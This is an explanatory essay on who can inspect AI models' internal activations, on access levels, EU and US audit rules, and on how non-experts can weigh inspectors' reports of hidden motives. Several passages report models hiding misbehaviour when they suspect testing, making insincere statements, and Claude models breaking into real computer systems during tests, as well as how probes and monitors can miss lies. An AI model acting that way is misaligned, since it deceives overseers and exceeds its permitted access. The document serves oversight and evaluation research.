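An inspector needs a way to record the model's activations. Anyone with suitable computers can do this for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. But the best-known chatbots run on models whose weights are secret, so only the companies that built those models can grant access, and they have mostly kept it for their own employees.

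### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees can save every activation, change activations to see the effect, read all of the model's written reasoning, and search its training data.

The open model Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each, or about 655,000 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, saving them all for a 1,000-token answer takes 1.3 gigabytes. A probe that uses one layer needs only about 16 megabytes of that and adds almost no computation. A natural language autoencoder requires far more computation because the developer has to train two more copies of the model.

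Even a developer's staff have no known answer to check their findings against when they look for a motive that nobody deliberately gave the model. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5, but the model's activations gave only weak evidence that some of its statements were insincere. People outside the company learn only what it chooses to publish.

### Government institutes and hired evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute has people who can read a model's activations. Cooney and colleagues built their probes there, but on open models. When the institute investigated Mythos 5, it worked without information about the model's training and relied mainly on its behaviour and written reasoning.

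Some developers have given government institutes other kinds of privileged access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let the British institute and its American counterpart test several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and told them about known weaknesses. This access helps an institute judge the filters, but it doesn't reveal what the model represents.

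Companies also let private evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, test models before release. These evaluators can usually question a model and sometimes read its reasoning, but they often have little time. Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Evaluators this short of time can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

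Outside evaluators must also take some things on trust. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That statement is testimony from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels so that companies, evaluators and regulators could say precisely what an evaluator had been able to do. They had in mind tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but a search for hidden aims would need the same kinds of access. Each level includes everything in the one before:

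| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, and versions without the usual safety training or filters | The company's standing instructions to the model, the subjects its safety training covered, and how well its filters work | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | The probabilities of possible next words, and further training on the evaluator's own examples | How the company ran its own tests, and the settings used for the released product | At least 20 working days |
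| AL3 | All activations, with the ability to change them, and full control over further training | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

AL2 may be more useful for detecting lies than it seems, because an evaluator could ask a model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This method worked about as well as a probe in FAR.AI's tests.

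Only AL3 would let an evaluator train a probe on the model or weaken its internal representation of being tested. AL3 would also give the evaluator much more information about the training data. That might help just as much, since the one team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game had only an ordinary user's access to the model and no training data.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

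### The case for letting outsiders see activations

Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued for more access in May 2026. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in black-box tests weak evidence of how the model will behave with real users. Apollo wants evaluators who cannot check for this awareness to assume that it is always present.

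It gives an example from its work with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers deleted passages of the model's reasoning where it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary user can't edit a model's reasoning partway through, so this experiment required special access.

It did not require activations, however. Apollo argues for including them because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing about it. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned such a suspicion 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's probes and a tool that turns activations into text found unspoken suspicion 6.5% of the time, though that figure depends on how reliable these tools are.

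Experiments that change a model's activations are better evidence. Anthropic reduced internal signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour, much as it had with Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and outsiders would need similar access to repeat them.

Apollo therefore asks companies to give outside evaluators the same access their own evaluators had, unless the companies can show that it is unnecessary or that something else works equally well. Evaluators should get activations by default when there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or is deliberately underperforming. If a company can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, it should also let outsiders test the model with that suspicion suppressed. Evaluators could run these tests without recording any activations,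 but they would have to trust the company's account of what it had suppressed.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

A company's most valuable secret is usually the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model. Charnock and colleagues accept that white-box access makes theft easier. Someone who can record enough activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect an answer) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal the size of a model's layers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safety training.

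The other objection is cost. Employees have to set up secure access and supervise the evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues propose two main ways to protect the weights. Evaluators could send instructions to the company's servers and receive only the activations they ask for, or they could work on the company's premises under supervision. Other industries already screen visiting inspectors, escort them, and have them read sensitive documents in special rooms. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, log what they do, and appoint one employee to act as their contact.

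These precautions are credible because banks and drug manufacturers already use similar ones, but nobody will know how well they would work or what they would cost until someone tries them on a closed model. They also create a problem for the evaluator. If the tests run on the company's computers, the company may learn what they are and could train its next model to pass them. Amodei's comparison with a hidden exam applies here too.

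Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer, could in principle hide the weights from the evaluator and the tests from the company. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

### What European rules require

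Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a company can follow the code without letting outsiders see its model's activations.

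Apollo points out that the code already mentions activations as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators, where appropriate. It wants official guidelines to treat access to activations as state of the art for outside evaluators too. The disagreement is partly about whether that standard should follow what companies currently do. If it does, white-box access can't become state of the art until companies grant it, and they have little reason to grant it while the standard doesn't require it.

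The AI Act goes further than the code. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they don't comply. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit with these powers.

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information it has requested isn't enough to show whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 92* lists access through an API, the usual way programs send a model questions, or through other technical means, including source code.

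Source code, the program that runs a model, wouldn't reveal a hidden aim without the weights. A draft of the detailed rules was more explicit about access, which could include the weights, the computers that host the model, and permission to inspect and modify, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. An inspector with all of that could record activations. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means of access, and their preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls for the Commission to specify the means, components and conditions.

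European law can therefore give regulators access to a model's internals, but the Commission started by asking developers for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August.

### What six companies have promised in the United States

Six American companies have instead made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, their heads and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the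 results.

Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which describes the accord, does not mention any right for the auditor to see activations or weights. The audit could still involve them if a company monitors its models with probes, because the auditor would then need to find out how many lies the probes miss. But an auditor could also read the company's policies, look through some logs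 and report that the monitoring works.

The promise doesn't rule out such a narrow audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define what makes an assessor qualified or independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells these assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. A novice who hears that a model has passed an audit should ask whether the auditor examined the model, its internals or only the company's procedures.

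### Open models and public tools

A university or business that runs an open-weight model can record and change any activation without the developer's permission. Government institutes have usually had less access than this to closed models. The weights of a small model such as Gemma 2 9B take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. Those of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes and need a server with specialised chips. A programmer with some experience of machine learning can train a simple probe with free software and a few hundred examples, though checking what the probe has learned takes much more skill.

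These organisations usually can't check how the developer trained the model. Few developers publish all their training data, and fewer still publish what they rewarded the model for, so evidence of the developer's motives may be missing even when every weight is public.

People who don't program can use Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the features that sparse autoencoders have found in open models. A visitor can type a sentence, see which features become active, and read the passages that activate each feature most strongly. For some models, the visitor can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's answers change. Language models write many of the feature labels, and those labels can be wrong.

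Finding such a feature in Gemma, Google's open model, doesn't show whether Gemini, Google's closed model, has one. The two have different weights. A direction from one model generally means nothing in another, because the numbers in their activations don't correspond, and one model may have more of them than the other. An inspector would have to build a new probe for Gemini, which requires access to Gemini's activations.

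An inspector also can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another. Al Zami and colleagues' direction for whether a model knows an answer helped detect lies by Llama but failed on Gemma. Research on open models can show that a method is worth trying on a closed model, but someone with access to the closed model must still test it.

### What can an ordinary user check?

A chatbot user can save the conversation, ask the same question in different ways and compare the answers without special skill or equipment. But the user normally can't see the model's activations, the probabilities of other answers or the company's instructions to the model. Some chatbots show only a summary of the model's written reasoning.

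The user also can't confirm that an inspector examined the model that is answering them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, so that the version tested differs from the one the company releases. The company may later update the model, switch to a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Asking the chatbot which model it is isn't a reliable check, since Google's researchers got Gemini to identify itself as Qwen.

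A digital fingerprint could solve part of this problem. A standard formula turns the file of weights into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the string. If an inspector published the fingerprint of the model they examined, anyone running an open model could check their own copy against it. Users of a closed chatbot have no copy to check, so they would need proof that its answers came from weights with that fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could in principle provide this while keeping the weights secret. But Charnock and colleagues think this is another tool that is probably not yet efficient enough for large computations.

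A model can behave differently under different instructions even when its weights stay the same, as FAR.AI's test model did with business customers and free users. An inspector can therefore examine the right weights and still miss the biased advice that some users get.

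## How far can a non-expert rely on an inspection?

A chatbot user who can't record a model's activations has to rely on someone else's interpretation of them. To decide whether to trust the model, the user must first decide whether to trust the inspector, who is usually a human expert whose mind the user can't see into either. The inspection still helps if the inspector is easier to judge than the model.

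### What can a novice find out about an inspector?

Goldman calls the statements in an expert's argument esoteric if only experts can check them, and exoteric if outsiders can too. An inspection report contains both. A novice can't tell whether the inspector chose the right layer for a probe, but can see whether the report includes the number of lies the method missed and whether the inspector tried a simpler method first. Anthropic's researchers, for example, compared their sparse autoencoder with an ordinary document search. However, Goldman thinks novices learn most from experts' arguments when two experts answer each other's objections. Published inspections often go unchallenged because nobody but the inspectors has had access to the model.

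Agreement from a second inspector helps only if that inspector could have caught the first one's mistake. Two inspectors who train their probes on the same instructions may both confuse lying with disobedience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Claude comes from the same developer as those models and may share their blind spots. Its agreement would be useful to a novice who had reason to think Claude would have objected to a wrong conclusion.

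Credentials are also weaker evidence of reliability here than in older professions. An accountant's licence is good evidence because accountants broadly agree on what a correct audit looks like. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, reports that the field has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. It also warns that an explanation may reflect a story people have imposed on the model. A doctorate in machine learning shows that an inspector understands models, but it is weak evidence that the inspector's readings are right.

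### Which result would the inspector prefer?

The inspectors with the most access usually work for the developer, which benefits when its product looks safe. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was analysing the incidents itself and planned to work with METR on an independent review. Such a review gives the novice a second source with less at stake. But an outside reviewer who hopes to be invited back shares the developer's interest to a lesser degree, like Goldman's witness who depends on defence lawyers for future work.

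An inspector can mislead people without reporting anything false. One who runs ten probes might publish only the one that found nothing. An inspector might also repeat a test until the model passes, as Steven Laken did with Lorne Semrau's brain scans. A non-expert therefore needs to know about every test the inspector ran, including any left out of the report.

A novice can also decide which of an inspector's results to discount by considering which results would benefit the inspector. When Anthropic reported weak evidence of insincerity in Mythos 5's activations, the result was unflattering to its own product. The company had less reason to invent that result than a reassuring one, although it may gain from a reputation for candour. A business that sells lie detectors for models has the opposite interest, because alarming results help to sell them.

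### Can a novice keep score?

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, and inspectors can build one too. If a test's organiser plants an aim in a model and reveals it after the inspection, a reader who understands nothing about activations can check whether the inspectors reported it.

The reader can also work out how likely an inspector was to succeed by luck. Suppose the organiser tosses a coin for each of ten models to decide whether to plant an aim, and the inspector must say which models have one. A guesser would get at least eight right about 5% of the time (56 chances in 1,024). A test is harder to pass by luck if the inspector must also describe the aim. For example, a guesser would have been unlikely to name the aim in Anthropic's auditing game. Goldman makes a similar point about doctors, who have to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands.

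One expert's good record can also be a reason to trust others who don't have one yet. Goldman argues that if some experts have proved themselves, a novice can reasonably infer that the people those experts train have some of the same knowledge, and can rely on the proven experts' opinion of other experts. So a few well-tested inspectors could vouch for many more.

However, a method's results on one model may not predict its results on another. Cooney and colleagues found that the follow-up question wording that worked best overall was not the best on every model. On Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, the alternatives did better. A method's average score may therefore not apply to the chatbot a novice uses.

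### Does judging inspectors itself take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that Goldman's sources can't settle a serious dispute between experts. He agrees that they are real signs of reliability and that people use them, but he objects that when a novice is truly at a loss, using them well requires the knowledge the novice lacks.

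Levy goes through the sources one by one. A skilled debater working for an industry may sound better than a real expert. To learn from agreement, the novice must know whether the experts reached their views independently enough. But scientists have to rely on one another, and the right amount of reliance differs between fields, so only an insider can distinguish healthy cooperation from groupthink. Interests are also hard to compare. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Even a track record can be ambiguous, since a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

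Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert judges a question in someone else's field. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between rival experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge, so we have reason to doubt the novice's choice. In his view, people use Goldman's sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a well-known university, for example, will trust the researchers it employs. This works if the university deserves trust, but someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can use the same sources just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong experts.

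Part of this argument doesn't apply to tests with planted aims, because a novice needs no technical knowledge to see that an inspector has repeatedly failed to find the planted aim. It would be reasonable to give little weight to that inspector's reports of finding no hidden aim. Levy accepts that outsiders can easily check some track records, but he thinks such records usually settle disputes quickly, so they don't help with the disputes that remain. That reply is weaker here because these tests are new and their results have had little time to settle disputes.

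An inspector's pass is harder to interpret than a failure. It shows that the inspector can find an aim somebody planted, but the novice wants to know whether the inspector was right to find nothing in a commercial chatbot, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Researchers disagree about how closely planted aims resemble those that arise in ordinary training, and a novice can't settle the matter. Levy anticipates this difficulty when he says that disputes about track records are often about whether past successes are relevant.

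The novice also has to trust the organiser to keep the answer secret, choose fair tests and publish the failures. If the developer plants the aims, employs the inspectors and reports the scores, the novice relies on the developer throughout. Levy's own proposal would help. He wants institutions that make signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers no longer knew sellers personally. A public body could plant the aims and publish every inspector's score. Levy is right that such tests extend trust rather than replace it, since the novice would still have to trust that body, but judging one organiser is easier than judging every inspector's methods.

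### How much is a second-hand reading worth?

Suppose that 2% of models have a hidden motive, and that an inspection flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have a hidden motive, and the inspection flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. A flag therefore raises the chance of a hidden motive from 2% to about 27% (180 out of 670). Most flagged models still have no hidden motive, because models without one are so much more common. The inspection clears 9,330 models, of which 20 have a hidden motive, so being cleared lowers the chance to about 0.2%.

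These figures assume that the method works as well on this model as it did in tests. If the model tells an unfamiliar kind of lie and recall falls to 40%, the inspection misses 120 of the 200 hidden motives. The chance of a hidden motive after a clean reading is then 120/9,430, or about 1.3%, compared with 2% before the inspection.

They also assume that the inspector reports the result honestly. Suppose instead that recall is 90% again, but one report in five says "clean" whatever the inspector found. The chance that a model gets a clean report is then:

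- with a hidden motive: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28
- without one: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96

That makes 56 clean reports on models with a hidden motive and 9,408 on the others, so a model with a clean report still has about a 0.6% chance of having a hidden motive. The table also includes an inspector with the opposite interest, who reports a hidden motive one time in five regardless of what the inspection found.

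| | Chance of a hidden motive after a positive report | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Method works as tested, honest reports | 27% | 0.2% |
| Recall falls to 40% | 14% | 1.3% |
| One report in five says "clean" regardless | 27% | 0.6% |
| One report in five says "hidden motive" regardless | 7% | 0.2% |

A clean report is reassuring because the inspection misses few hidden motives, only 20 in this example, so even a modest number of extra misses makes it much less reassuring. When recall falls to 40%, the misses rise sixfold and so does the chance of a hidden motive after a clean report, while the chance after a positive report falls by only about half. False "clean" reports nearly triple the misses, but they don't affect the value of a positive report because they remove one in five flags, correct and mistaken alike.

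Developers mostly benefit when an inspection finds nothing wrong, so their reassurances deserve more skepticism. For a company that sells detection tools, the last row of the table is the greater concern.

An inspection that finds a problem also gives other people something to check, as when descriptions of Claude's activations led researchers to faulty training examples. If an inspection finds nothing, other people have no further evidence to follow up, so they may not notice a mistake in it.

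A clean reading is least reliable when there is already good reason to suspect a model. If a model's behaviour had raised the chance of a hidden motive to 30%, a clean reading would lower it to about 4% if the inspection detects 90% of hidden motives, but only to about 21% if it detects 40%.

### Do people give too much weight to evidence from inside the head?

Few people will do this arithmetic, and many may be impressed that the evidence seems to come from inside the mind. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision‐Making* (McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, 2011) tested this with 330 people who read a summary of a murder trial. In some versions, one of three lie detectors indicated that the defendant had lied when he denied the crime: a polygraph, a camera that measured the temperature of his face, or an fMRI scan. Other versions had no lie detector.

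Jarrett (2011) reports in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* that 76% of participants who read about the brain scan thought the defendant was guilty, compared with 47% to 53% in the other groups. When an expert in the story warned that the scans were unreliable, guilty verdicts fell to about the level of the groups without scan evidence. The participants were students reading a two-page summary, so real jurors who hear a whole trial and discuss it might react differently.

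The warning's effect suggests that stating a method's limits clearly could stop readers from overrating it. In court, the opposing lawyer has a reason to raise those limits, but a company's report on its own model faces no such opponent, so a non-expert depends on the company or outside critics for the warning.

Researchers have disagreed about whether pictures of the brain make a claim more persuasive. In 2008, McCabe and Castel found that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). Participants read an article about using brain scans to detect criminals, then rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. Across the old and new experiments, the image raised agreement by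 only 0.07 points, compared with 0.26 in the 2008 experiment, and the true effect could be zero.

Studies of mock jurors support the same conclusion. In the four experiments of *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), brain images had no detectable effect on verdicts or sentences beyond that of spoken testimony about the brain. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019), a review that excluded studies of lie detection, also found that images had no special power to persuade.

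Words about the brain seem to have more effect than pictures of it. Michael and colleagues also repeated a study in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings, and adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The mock jurors in 2011 had also read an account of the scan, so the two sets of findings are compatible. A picture may add little once people have read that the evidence comes from the brain.

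Some tools describe a model's activations in sentences. Readers might find such a description more persuasive than a probe's score, even when the score is better evidence. The description may appear to state the model's thoughts, but it comes from a long computation, and some of its details may be false. An essay published by KNKX (2013) explains a similar point by the philosopher Adina Roskies, that a brain image can look like a photograph of the mind although producing one takes a great deal of analysis and many assumptions.

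Fewer studies have examined how people react to readings of a model's internals. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people used a display that showed how instructions to a chatbot changed its activations. They trusted the system more afterwards but felt no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The researchers see this as a good sign, because seeing how the system worked raised people's trust without making them overestimate their control over it. But trust is useful only if it follows the evidence, so researchers would need to test whether people trust a model less when its activations reveal a problem.

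*PatchLens* (2026) reviews studies of an older kind of explanation, which highlights the parts of a text or picture that supposedly mattered most to a model. Users often assumed that the highlighted parts had caused the answer, even when the model didn't rely on them. Explanations helped people trust language models appropriately in some studies and made them too trusting in others. Machine-learning practitioners also trusted these tools too much and used them for purposes they didn't suit, so some technical training doesn't always prevent these mistakes. According to *PatchLens*, this research had not addressed whether non-experts can use explanations based on a model's internal mechanisms well.

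### What do developers say about relying on their tools?

The people who build these tools often describe them more cautiously than their companies' publicity does. Anthropic says on its website that its techniques reveal models' inner workings "in plain language" and make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. It introduces one tool with the phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers of *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results for other researchers, to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. That request applies only to the collection, and the company's full papers deserve more weight.

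In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although these tools already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production. The team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

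This advice is credible partly because it goes against the team's interest in promoting its own work, though a warning can also protect a company if a tool fails. Others have reached similar views. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they fail. A year before, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was giving up its attempt to completely reverse-engineer models and would judge its progress by experimental results. That change may help novices, since an experiment can produce a score they can understand.

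OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what the company's AI agents do, further automated investigation, and a human response. This resembles the National Research Council's advice that a failed polygraph should lead only to more investigation. But if the later layers examined only what the probes had flagged, a clean reading would end the inspection, and any lies the probes missed would go undetected.

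### What should a novice ask about a published reading?

A non-expert can check a report for answers to the following questions without understanding how the method works. Any missing answer is a reason to rely on the report less.

- Who made the reading, who paid for it, and would they have published the opposite result? It is a good sign if the inspector promised to publish before knowing the outcome.
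- Did the inspector examine the same model that the public uses, with the same instructions? A reading from an earlier version, or from a chatbot set up for different customers, may not apply.
- Has anyone else tested the method on models with planted aims and kept the answers secret? The report should say how many aims the method missed and how often it raised a false alarm.
- Were the lies in those tests like the ones that matter here? A method that catches false answers to trivia questions may not catch a financial adviser that leaves out a fee.
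- How likely was a hidden motive before the reading? A flag means much more if the model has already behaved suspiciously.
- What did the reading add for someone who had already read the transcript and questioned the model?
- Did the inspector change the activations and see the behaviour change as predicted? If so, did other changes of the same size have less effect?
- Has anyone with a different method, and no stake in the result, reached the same conclusion?
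- What would happen if the reading were wrong? A doubtful flag may be reason enough to get a second opinion on medical advice, while a clean reading from the developer is a poor reason to go without one.
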